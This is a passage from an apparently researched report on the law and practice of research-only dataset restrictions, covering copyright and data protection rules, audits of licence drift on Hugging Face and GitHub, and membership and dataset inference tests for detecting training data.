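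Companies have to rely on Article 4 of the directive, under which a restriction can be stronger than it would be in the United States. A dataset maker with an EU database right can reserve the right to mine, and the reservation binds people who never agreed to a contract. A sentence with no contractual force might therefore still work as a reservation if the maker states it in an appropriate form, such as machine-readable text for material on the public internet. The phrase "for research purposes only" in a PDF that no download program reads is a doubtful reservation, and a CC BY tag on the files would defeat it anyway.

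In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the research exception covered LAION's copy of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, the German photographer who brought the case. LAION, a German non-profit, had built a dataset of links to billions of online images with their captions. It downloaded the photograph from a stock agency, whose terms prohibited automated downloading, to check whether the caption matched the picture. The Copyright Office mentions the case as one of the few on the subject.

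Kneschke argued that LAION was serving commercial developers. The court replied that LAION released the dataset free of charge, and that its purpose did not become commercial just because companies could also use the data. A company's influence could have disqualified LAION from the exception only if the company controlled LAION and had preferential access to the results, which Kneschke had not shown. This is a much narrower test for data laundering than the Copyright Office's, which treats any relevant financial relationship as evidence. A sponsor that gets the data on the same day as everyone else would pass the Hamburg court's test, but its funding could still count as evidence of laundering in the United States.

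The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research one, because the agency's prohibition, written in ordinary English, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Software can read English prohibitions far better now, so the same wording might count as machine-readable for a newer dataset. The court ruled only on the copy LAION made to build its dataset, so the decision does not settle what a company may later do with that dataset.

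None of these exceptions lets a maker publish the papers it has mined. Article 3 allows a university to store its copies securely and keep them for research, including checking results, but not to post them for the public. UK law is stricter. Without the owner's consent, someone who makes a copy under the exception infringes copyright by passing it to another person or using it for anything but the permitted analysis. The Copyright Office reports a similar limit in Singapore, where a person who copies works for computational analysis may supply the copies to others only to verify results or do joint research. These are research-only restrictions in the strict sense, and they bind users even if the dataset's page doesn't mention them.

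Some of this may change. In December 2024 the British government consulted on adding an opt-out exception like the EU's, but creators strongly opposed it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4. The Copyright Office understands this duty to cover companies that train elsewhere and sell in the EU. On that reading, American developers who sell there would have to account for a reservation in a European dataset.

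### Information about people

Whether a review score embarrasses someone matters under data protection law but not under copyright law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people even if it is already public, so it applies to authors' names, their scores and the remarks they left in source files.

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The GDPR presumes that later research use is compatible, as long as the researchers take safeguards such as replacing names with codes where they can. It makes no such presumption for recruitment, so a university can reuse conference records for research much more easily than an employer can reuse the university's dataset for hiring.

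An employer in the EU that downloaded review scores to compare job candidates would become responsible for that data under the GDPR. It would need its own legal basis for using the scores, and would normally have to tell the candidates within a month and deal with any objections. European law therefore gives some support to Boriceanu and colleagues' request that nobody use their author rankings in hiring, although their paper created no legal obligation. Candidates can complain to a regulator or sue, which they could not do under a licence between other people. UK law explicitly excludes data used to make decisions about particular individuals from its special rules for research, except in approved medical research.

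The GDPR doesn't apply to an American employer that reads the rankings to fill a job in Ohio, or to scores that nobody can trace to a person. Research under the GDPR includes privately funded work and technological development, so a company's laboratory can qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research that would expressly allow commercial aims.

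Facial images have produced more litigation than scholarly records have. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face, and lets people sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Research is not a general defence. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of measurements from about a million faces to help researchers make facial recognition less biased. The photographs came from Flickr under Creative Commons licences. Two Illinois residents whose faces were in the dataset sued IBM, and also sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it.

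The photographers' licences were no defence to these claims, because a photographer can't consent for the person in the picture. But whether the Illinois law protects that person depends on where the download took place and who did it. The suits against Microsoft and Amazon failed in 2022 because a judge in Washington State found that the companies had done too little in Illinois for the law to apply. The law also exempts financial institutions, and several courts have counted universities among them because of their student loans.

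A paper's licence covers only the author's rights. If an article published under CC BY includes a patient's photograph, the licence does not replace the patient's consent.

Regulators can sometimes order a developer to delete a model because of the data used to train it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures after misleading them about it. Everalbum had to delete the face data and the models and algorithms it had developed with the pictures. In the EU, the board of national data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a regulator may order the deletion of a model that was unlawfully trained on personal data.

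These orders go further than anything a dataset's maker is likely to win in a contract dispute, but they depend on somebody noticing the breach and a regulator choosing to act. If a company publicly promised to use a dataset only for research and then broke that promise, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive. It would not have that basis for acting against a company that promised nothing, and it has little power over non-profits.

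### Banned practices and exempt research

The EU's AI Act regulates systems and models, so it affects datasets mostly through what people build with them. It exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A doctoral student could train a model on review scores to study bias in peer review without having to comply with the Act. If the student's new company later sold the model to universities as a recruitment tool, the exemption would no longer apply and the company would take on the Act's duties.

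Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, some forms of social scoring, guessing employees' emotions at work, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. A permissive licence is no defence. Few datasets built from papers would be much use for these practices, though. Yang and colleagues worry about hiring by review scores, but that is probably not one of the banned practices. Social scoring covers treating people badly in a context unrelated to the data, or out of proportion to their behaviour, and a candidate's papers are related to an academic job.

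The Act instead classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk, which allows it but requires measures such as risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. Labels as unreliable as those in Boriceanu and colleagues' dataset would make those duties hard to meet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. They would apply to the software, so they would not cover a committee that copied two numbers from a PDF.

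### Export controls and published research

Export controls are the laws that most directly address fears about dangerous science, because governments use them to keep weapons-related technology from particular countries and users. But they largely exempt published research. The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover most unclassified technology that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A paper on arXiv and a dataset that anyone can download and share both meet that test. EU rules have a similar exemption for information in the public domain.

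Under this wording, a dataset on a dangerous pathogen might no longer count as published if cautious makers put it behind an access gate and forbid recipients to pass it on. Sending it to an approved colleague abroad could then require an export licence if it contained controlled technology. Posting the same files for everyone would avoid that requirement. Under the EU definition, copyright restrictions do not take information out of the public domain, but there is no such exception for contractual restrictions.

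The danger is limited because most scientific data contains no controlled technology, facts already in published papers still count as published, and US rules also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to share broadly. A team with sensitive data should still get advice before restricting it, even if the restriction is meant as a precaution.

### Which rules reach a harmful use?

Most of these laws respond to how someone obtained or copied the data. Only some look at what the person then does with it.

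| Rule | What brings it into play | Harmful uses it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, fair use and mining exceptions | Copying protected expression | Only those that involve copying |
| Data protection | Using information about identifiable people | Profiling, unfair hiring, exposure of private remarks |
| Illinois biometric law | Collecting face scans without consent | The collection itself, whatever follows |
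| FTC powers | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Harm to consumers, including through broken promises |
| AI Act | A banned practice or regulated system in the EU | Manipulation, some scoring of people, poorly controlled hiring software |
| Export controls | Transfers of controlled technology, or help for weapons programmes | Weapons work, with most published information exempt |

The company with a research assistant has serious exposure only in the first row. It may owe money to authors whose paragraphs it copied, even though nobody has suffered an obvious injury. An employer who rejects a young researcher because of an unreliable ranking has done more damage, but may not have copied anything that anyone owns. In Europe, the researcher could turn to data protection law. In much of the United States, the researcher might have no claim unless the employer had discriminated on a ground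 such as race or sex.

Leaks in source files are easier to deal with legally. Logging in to an account with a stranger's leaked password is a crime in the United States and most of Europe, even if the password was public or the intruder was doing research. Publishing a searchable table of authors' private comments would raise data protection problems in the EU, and the researchers who published it would have to explain why their study needed the names.

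The gap is widest for Zhou and colleagues' viral protein benchmark. Someone who used its rankings to choose a model for designing a more transmissible virus would not infringe copyright or handle personal data. The export rules exempt the published measurements, but they forbid Americans to knowingly assist weapons programmes, even with exempt information. US law also makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon. These prohibitions cover the conduct that Zhou and colleagues fear, but they require proof of what the person knew or intended, and downloading a public benchmark doesn't show either.

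## Have research-only restrictions held in practice?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how people use restricted datasets made from scientific papers. The closest evidence comes from collections of photographs and from audits of licence labels on Hugging Face and GitHub. It suggests that a research-only restriction usually disappears when somebody builds something new from the data. It is much harder to tell how often anyone then breaks the restriction.

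### What became of three datasets of people

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced what happened to three well-known image datasets after their release. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs, gathered through search engines, of about 100,000 supposed celebrities. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), these people included journalists and privacy advocates who had never agreed to appear. DukeMTMC was video footage of people on Duke University's campus. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was a 2007 collection for testing whether a program could tell that two photographs showed the same person.

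The three datasets had different terms. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from passing the data on. DukeMTMC had a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, and LFW had no licence.

Peng and his co-authors sampled 946 papers that cited one of the datasets or a known derivative, and checked whether the researchers had used the data or only mentioned it. They found 179 papers that used MS-Celeb-1M in some form, 114 that used DukeMTMC and 152 that used LFW. These are minimum figures, because many papers used derivatives that the team didn't know to look for.

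The clearest evidence about licences came from GitHub, where the team found 21 repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the non-commercial research designation. The other 18 carried licences that allow commercial use, so a company that downloaded one of those models would have seen a licence that appeared to permit building a face recognition product with it. The count does not measure how many companies did so.

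LFW shows how a research dataset can become a commercial one without anybody breaking a rule. Of the results listed on its website, commercial systems produced three of the 38 added before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2010 the best system was right 84.5% of the time on the easiest version of the test, which was too poor for most products, but by 2021 the best score was 99.9%. In 2019, after companies had been advertising their scores for years, the makers added a disclaimer that nobody should use LFW to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for a commercial purpose.

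Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence that DukeMTMC was used commercially. They point out, though, that a ban on commercial use doesn't cover governments, and the people in the footage may worry more about a police force that tracks people between cameras than about a company.

*An Ethical Highlighter* describes a similar problem with MegaFace, another face dataset. Creative Commons licences forbade commercial use of 69% of its images, yet papers citing MegaFace show that companies had obtained the dataset. The companies' researchers may have used it only for research, but the makers of MegaFace had no practical way to check.

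### Use after retraction

Microsoft and the Duke researchers withdrew their datasets in 2019, after journalists and activists criticised how the images were collected and how other people were using them. Withdrawing the data is the obvious next step when a restriction has failed.

Withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did not work well. In a sample of about a fifth of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. If the sample was representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365. Some of those projects must have started before the withdrawal, but the data also remained easy to get. Anyone could still download MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, and 20 of the 21 repositories with trained models were still available.

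Most people used the withdrawn data through derived datasets. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derivatives. The most popular derivative was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images of individual pedestrians used to train programs to recognise the same person on different cameras. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the original's annotations. Deleting the original did not remove the cropped copy hosted on someone else's website.

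The withdrawals also gave users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told the press that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised publicly for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the dataset's page showed only an error. A doctoral student who found a copy in 2020 might have thought that a server had failed.

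When the dataset was retracted, Microsoft's licence disappeared along with the website. That made things worse, because the licence had prohibited redistribution, and people who found a copy of the data elsewhere could no longer look up the terms.

Yet nearly all of this continued use was academic research. The researchers who trained a pedestrian tracker on DukeMTMC in 2020 ignored its withdrawal, and some arguably contributed to surveillance, but they probably complied with a licence that forbade only commercial use. The people in the footage had more reason to object to the research than to the licence breaches.

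### How a trained model gets round the restriction

Users of ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image-recognition systems, must promise to use it "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes". Companies still routinely benefit from it, because they don't need the photographs to do so.

Suppose a university laboratory accepts ImageNet's terms, downloads the photographs and trains a model on them. The model learns to recognise edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any task involving pictures. The laboratory publishes the model's weights under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that allows nearly any use as long as people keep certain notices. A manufacturer then downloads the weights and trains the model a little further on its own pictures of faulty parts. The manufacturer now has a commercial product that depends on ImageNet,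 although it has never seen ImageNet's terms.

Peng and colleagues think the manufacturer would have violated the licence fairly clearly if it had trained on the photographs directly. Downloading the weights has much the same effect, which they call a potential legal loophole. They found nine GitHub repositories that offered models trained on ImageNet under commercial licences. Keras and PyTorch, two of the most popular toolkits for building such systems, also included ready-to-use ImageNet models.

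To find out what practitioners thought, the team collected 14 posts from discussion sites in which people asked whether they could use such models commercially. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes data licences don't apply to the models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Another pointed out that it isn't easy to prove what a company trained its model on.

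The toolkits' representatives were more careful. Keras's representative thought that weights generally have their own licence and don't inherit the dataset's, but advised people to consult a lawyer. PyTorch's representative reported legal guidance that the weights might be far enough removed from the data for commercial use, and called it "a subjective matter of comfort". PyTorch has since become more cautious, warning in its current documentation, *Models and pre-trained weights*, that the models may have terms derived from their training data and leaving users to work out whether they have permission.

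Peng and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as tentative and anecdotal. People who post legal questions on forums are not a random sample, and someone with a good legal department would have little reason to ask there. The replies show that a restriction can fail even when nobody intends to violate it. The laboratory may think it is sharing research, while the manufacturer relies on the label it was given. Whether either has acted unlawfully depends on whether the dataset's terms apply to the model's weights, so Peng and colleagues advise dataset makers to state explicitly whether a restriction covers trained models.

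### Tracing labels from dataset to application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada (2025) have since looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, they collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for programs that load the more popular models, and confirmed from the code that 136,375 repositories call them. They compared the licence labels at each step, and they call the gradual loss of terms "licence drift".

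Models trained on datasets with a non-commercial label kept that type of label only 20.7% of the time, and applications using models with such a label kept it 6.7% of the time. Permissive labels were kept much more often, 82.8% of the time from dataset to model and 91.9% from model to application.

The study found that 35.5% of the links from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with more permissive terms. About 85% of these conflicts involved special machine-learning licences, which usually allow commercial use but ban specific harmful uses, such as surveillance. Only about a tenth involved non-commercial licences, so the 35.5% figure does not measure how often research-only restrictions were broken. At the earlier step, from dataset to model, non-commercial licences made up over a third of the conflicts.

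The 35.5% also depends on which licences count as compatible. Jewitt and his co-authors built their own table of compatible licences. The rate fell to 3.2% when they used the European Union's table and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. They argue that the older tables were designed for ordinary software and omit the duties in machine-learning licences. That is a good reason to prefer their table, but the result still depends on their interpretation of those duties, which no court has confirmed.

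In July 2026 the team published a second study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no recognisable licence. In the other 87,639, every category of licence that imposes substantial obligations survived from beginning to end less than 7% of the time, while permissive licences survived 95.1% of the time.

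One example is wukong100m, a dataset of images with Chinese captions, whose licence forbids commercial use and derivatives. 89 models list it as training data. Each developer had to give the new model a licence label and could have chosen another licence with a similar restriction, but none did.

A programmer who later picks one of the 89 models sees only the model's own label, which omits the ban. To discover the ban, the programmer would have to find wukong100m in the model's list of training datasets and read its page. The programmer then builds an application and gives it its own licence, which leaves the application's users another step removed from the ban.

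Restrictions can also disappear at the second step. Upstage released the language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. The application ai-gradio integrates that model but has no recognisable licence. A business that adopts ai-gradio would not learn from the application's label that SOLAR's licence prohibits commercial use.

### Why the two studies give different rates

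The 20.7% from 2025 and the "under 7%" from 2026 answer different questions.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What it follows | One link at a time | A chain from dataset to application |
| How it groups non-commercial licences | Separately from versions with share-alike or no-derivatives terms | Together with those versions and with no-derivatives licences |
| Survival of restrictive terms | Non-commercial: 20.7% to the model, then 6.7% to the application | Under 7% for every category with obligations |
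| Survival of permissive terms | 82.8%, then 91.9% | 95.1% |

To survive a whole chain, a restriction has to pass from dataset to model and then from model to application. If the two steps were independent, the 2025 rates of 20.7% and 6.7% would imply that about 1.4% of non-commercial labels reach an application, which fits the later result. The samples also differ. A dataset behind a very popular model appears in hundreds of chains, one for each application, so a few developers' choices can dominate the 2026 figures. The team also counted a licence as surviving if the application had it but the model did not.

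Careful record-keeping probably explains little of the 95.1% survival rate for permissive licences. In the 2025 study, 91.1% of the application licences in the chains were permissive, so if programmers chose their licences without looking at the data, about nine in ten permissive labels would still appear to survive. Most non-commercial labels would disappear for the same reason. The figures fit a habit of picking the usual licence better than they fit a deliberate effort to remove restrictions, although Jewitt and colleagues call the result "laundering", which suggests intent.

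### Why a missing label is not proof of a breach

A label states what uses are permitted, but most breaches depend on how people actually use the data. A student could train a model on non-commercial data and mislabel the model as free for any use, but if only other students downloaded it, nobody would have used the data commercially. A dataset's owner may also have given a developer separate permission, which the label wouldn't show.

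The inference is weaker still for applications, which the researchers identified by finding code that loads a model by name. Such code often doesn't include the model but downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. The programmer's licence then covers only the programmer's own code. Users of the program may still have to obey the model's licence, and it would help them to know about it, but the programmer hasn't necessarily relicensed anything.

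Copying wukong100m's label might not have helped. If a trained model legally counts as a derivative, the dataset's licence barred developers from sharing their models under any label. Otherwise, they may have had no duty to repeat the terms. Fair use or a text-mining exception might also have covered the training, regardless of the licence.

The audits can also miss violations. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the chains leave out developers who said nothing. They also leave out companies that trained models but published none. Someone who has knowingly broken a licence is unlikely to list the dataset. The audits can measure whether a restriction reached the next person but not whether that person obeyed it.

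Studies that rely on licence tags can miss a research-only restriction. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* requires visitors to accept non-commercial terms before they can get the files, and those terms also bind the employer of anyone who works for a company. But the page's licence tag is "other", followed by a reference to ImageNet's own agreement. Jewitt and colleagues treat "other" as unknown, so their 2026 study describes ImageNet as having no declared licence. The study links 243 models and 1,709 applications to ImageNet. None of them count towards the survival rate of restrictive licences, although ImageNet is probably the best-known research-only dataset in the field.

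The audit would be wrong in the opposite direction about the university team's hypothetical dataset, because Jewitt and colleagues would have classed it as permissive based on its CC BY tag. If the company's engineer trained a model on it and released the model under Apache-2.0, they would count the chain as one that kept the original terms.

### Labels that were wrong from the start

Both audits compare later licence labels with the first one, but the first can be wrong. People circulated Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, without permission from the books' owners. Jewitt and colleagues name Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on it. Users could not have learned of the problem from those models' own licence terms. In 2023 a Danish organisation representing rights holders forced the dataset's withdrawal.

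A developer who checked the label on Books3 and obeyed it would still have copied pirated books. Checking labels only helps if whoever wrote the original label checked where the material came from.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, compared the licences of nearly 4,000 datasets with the terms of their sources (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*). They traced each dataset to its sources by hand, often through a series of papers, websites and repositories. Only a quarter of the text datasets had non-commercial licences, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source.

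A dataset's licence often conflicts with the restrictions on its sources. Datasets that have a permissive licence or no licence, but draw on restricted sources, account for 79% of the text, 55% of the hours of speech and 65% of the hours of video. These shares are by volume, so a few huge datasets can strongly affect them.

Not all of the restrictions are research-only. For text, many come from the companies whose language models generated the data, such as OpenAI, which forbids using its models' output to develop competing models. For speech and video, they often come from websites, especially YouTube, whose terms prohibit automated collection. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether anyone could enforce these terms, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone could in the United States. But the finding matters for datasets such as *SciMDR*, whose questions were written by a language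 model. A team that builds a dataset this way may have to consider the model company's terms as well as the papers' licences, and a single Hugging Face tag can't describe both.

Even when a permissive label is correct, the licence text is often missing. The MIT and Apache licences allow reuse on condition that people pass on the licence and any copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked for these documents in supply chains where the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Where a dataset did have complete documents, 27.59% of the models trained on it preserved its copyright notice. Only 5.75% of applications did the same for their models.

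The team argues that people who rely on such labels may have no valid permission. That seems pessimistic. Anyone can look up the MIT licence, and a publisher who chose the label would have trouble persuading a court that it meant nothing. The comparison with software is more useful. Of the GitHub applications in the same chains, 74.2% had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Programmers have long put a licence file in a project's main folder, and they have tools that check for it. Dataset publishers have not picked up the habit, so a maker's research-only restriction is often not in a licence file that can be copied along with the data.

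### The record for scientific papers

None of these studies focuses on datasets made from papers. The nearest thing to a test case is S2ORC, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. When *S2ORC* (2019) introduced it, the corpus covered 81.1 million papers and included the full text of 8.1 million. The institute says it first released the corpus under a non-commercial licence.

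The Hugging Face page for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the site's most widely used models, lists S2ORC among the training data and gives the model's licence as Apache-2.0. The model turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, which lets a search engine find passages with similar meanings even if they share no words. Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use the model.

The model's documentation on Hugging Face lists about 1.17 billion training examples. Some 211 million of them, or 18%, come from S2ORC, mostly pairs of papers in which one cites the other. The developers drew more heavily on some sources than others, so S2ORC's share of the training may have been larger or smaller than that. They also used MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and answers that Microsoft released for research.

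The dates suggest that they used the non-commercial version of S2ORC. The file history on Hugging Face shows that the list of training sources was already more than three years old by early 2025. The institute moved S2ORC to its current distribution service in January 2023. The version there has a different licence, ODC-By, which allows commercial use with attribution.

So the non-commercial restriction on S2ORC probably disappeared when developers trained a model on its papers. That isn't necessarily a breach. The developers built the model during a community event, with hardware and advice from Google, and gave it away, so the training may well have been non-commercial. Nobody has settled whether the S2ORC licence covered the resulting weights. The companies that later built products on the model because it was labelled Apache-2.0 had more reason to worry.

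The institute then lifted its own restriction, but it still asks users to check whether the licence permits what they want to do with the papers in the corpus. AI2 gives a similar warning in its licence for the *Semantic Scholar API*, which now distributes S2ORC. It says that some of the data may be under a non-commercial licence and some belongs to third parties. A company that reads "ODC-By" as permission to republish every article would make the same mistake as the engineer in the invented example.

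We can't tell from one model how often users comply. Researchers could apply the method that Peng and his co-authors used on face datasets to S2ORC or unarXive, since many papers cite them. They might find fewer violations, because a company that dislikes the restriction on a full-text corpus can build its own from arXiv instead of breaking the terms.

### Users who complied

Companies that decide against using a dataset seldom announce it, so examples of compliance are harder to find than examples of lost labels. Still, three of the 21 repositories with MS-Celeb-1M models kept the research designation, and about one in five models trained on non-commercial datasets keep a non-commercial label. After the DukeMTMC withdrawal, some creators of derived datasets took theirs down too.

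Other users ask about the terms before going ahead. In *Is it allowed to train using Imagenet Database?*, a post on a machine-learning competition's forum, a contestant with the username "separate" asked whether ImageNet's non-commercial terms ruled out training on its photographs. The organisers told contestants to check that the licence permitted use in a contest with prizes. The contestant assumed that models someone else had trained on ImageNet were allowed. In *Are any of your pretrained models available for commercial use?*, a Hugging Face user looking for a model to use commercially asked why all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had an Apache label when its training data included MS MARCO. Both users had read the terms and wanted to follow them, but doing so was not easy.

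A few developers have organised their work around the restrictions. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small models that detect harmful text. The developers checked the licence of every training dataset and sorted the data into commercial and non-commercial groups, placing HateBR, a dataset labelled "research only", in the non-commercial group. They trained models with and without that group, and offer no model trained on the non-commercial data for anything beyond research. They published those models' scores only to show how much performance they lost by following the licences.

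IBM made a similar choice for a commercial product. In *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), its researchers present models that do much the same job as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and write that they "chose not to train on" MS MARCO because it is for research only, even though other open models had used it. IBM internally reviewed each dataset's licence, intended use and personal information. It reports that its models matched publicly available ones of similar size on standard tests, so avoiding the restricted data doesn't seem to have hurt their performance much. IBM also had a commercial reason to be careful, because it advertises the models to businesses as trained on data suitable for business use.

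IBM did train on pairs of papers that cite each other, and lists the S2ORC paper as a source. By then the Allen Institute had replaced S2ORC's non-commercial licence with one that allows commercial use, so a company could follow the terms for MS MARCO and still use S2ORC.

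## Can anyone prove that a model was trained on a restricted dataset?

A dataset's maker has to find out that a company used the data before complaining to the company, cutting off its access or suing it. Developers seldom disclose this. Jewitt and colleagues could trace only 7.1% of Hugging Face models to their training data, because the rest don't declare it. Licence drift also usually removes the restriction from the model's stated licence.

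The maker must therefore look for evidence in the model's behaviour or in the developer's records.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The probabilities that the model gives to a text; for the strongest tests, many comparison models | Training on that text or a close copy |
| Dataset inference | Usually the same probabilities, and similar text from outside the training data | Training on the dataset, if the two sets of text are truly alike |
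| Planted markers | Markers inserted before release, and a way to score them | Training on a copy that contained the markers |
| Disclosure and litigation | The developer's statements or internal records | Whatever the records show, sometimes including the source and purpose |

### Testing one passage at a time

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and training on a passage raises the probabilities of the words in it. The simplest test therefore measures how well the model predicts a passage and counts it as training data if the score passes a threshold. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so a common refinement is to subtract a second model's score, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes.

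Stronger tests require the tester to train many reference models, some with the passage and some without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random training passage than to a random unseen one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion parameters.

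Few dataset makers could afford even that. Cheaper tests, which need no reference models, often do no better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for them, but those studies compared passages from before and after the developer stopped collecting data. A test can do well on that comparison just by detecting newer topics.

Detection improves when a model trains on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A developer may well make several passes over a small, carefully written dataset, which may make it easier to detect than an ordinary web page.

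Even a test with a good average score might not convince a court. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the accuser has to show how rarely the test would give a false alarm. To do that, the accuser would need to know how the same model would have behaved if its developer had left the passage out, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large commercial model to check. The paper concludes that no such test on ordinary text can provide convincing proof.

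Their standard is strict. Civil courts weigh many kinds of imperfect evidence, and a suspicious score could reasonably prompt a letter to the developer, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many passages. In the standard version, the tester scores how well the model predicts a sample of the dataset and a reference sample that it has never seen, then runs a statistical test for whether it predicts the first better than the second. The two samples must be alike in every other way, or the test may pick up a difference in style or difficulty.

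Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods of this general kind on 25 models. In the evaluations where the researchers knew the right answer, the methods were correct in 201 of 335 (60%).

In a controlled setting, the standard method got 28 of 32 cases right and raised no false alarms. It did worse on OLMo 2, a model whose developers disclose their training data. At all three model sizes tested, it flagged the training portions of two benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, although the developers had not trained on either. Zarzecki and colleagues had used each benchmark's test portion as the reference sample, and suggest that the two portions differed in difficulty or construction.

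On medical models, the method erred in the other direction, missing 10 of 14 cases in which developers had trained on a set of medical questions but raising no false alarms on the 14 unseen sets. A developer could escape detection in one field and be falsely accused in another. The method's usual threshold is also lenient, allowing a false alarm in one case out of ten even if the two samples are perfectly matched.

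*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes making these tests easier to run by generating the reference sample with a language model. Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with samples of 2,000 documents and found that it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases, because the generated text was too easy to tell from the real text. The figure rose to 23 when they used a generator trained on far more text.

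Most commercial services return text without the probabilities the model assigned to it. The method Zhou, Yang and colleagues present in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only the text, but the tester has to train two groups of reference models, one with the dataset and one without. The method in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also works without probabilities, but the tester has to train the suspect model further and measure how much its answers change, which is impossible if the company doesn't allow further training.

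A dataset's maker can solve the hardest problem, getting a reference sample, before release. The university team in the invented example had 50,000 question-and-answer pairs. It could have kept a random 5,000 private and published the other 45,000. The two groups would then differ only by chance, and a model trained on the underlying papers but not on the dataset should do about equally well on both. This comparison is much fairer than one between a benchmark's existing portions, and the dataset's users lose only a tenth of the questions.

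### Why papers are a hard case

The same trick is much harder with papers, because they are already public. A paper may be on arXiv, on a publisher's site and in several corpora, such as S2ORC and unarXive. A model that can reproduce a paragraph from it was probably trained on a copy, but that doesn't show which copy. Even a perfect membership test on the paragraph could not show that a company used unarXive rather than downloading the paper from arXiv, which any company may do.

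Near-copies make it unclear what counts as training on a particular text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it, while a lightly edited training text may no longer match the original. Scientific papers overlap with many other texts, including preprints, conference versions, theses that reuse a chapter and surveys that repeat the main result.

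Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random from a list, and that a developer removed all her books from its training data. The model would still predict "Harry Potter" better than the rejected names, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries. A well-known paper has a similar effect on a smaller scale, so a model that can summarise the paper's findings may have learned them only from the abstract and from later papers that discuss it.

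Comparing papers by date doesn't prove that a model was trained on the older ones. Researchers compared arXiv papers from the month before the training cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with papers from the month after. The two sets were similar enough for a fair comparison. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the developers may have collected their arXiv papers much earlier than the cutoff, in which case neither set was in the training data.

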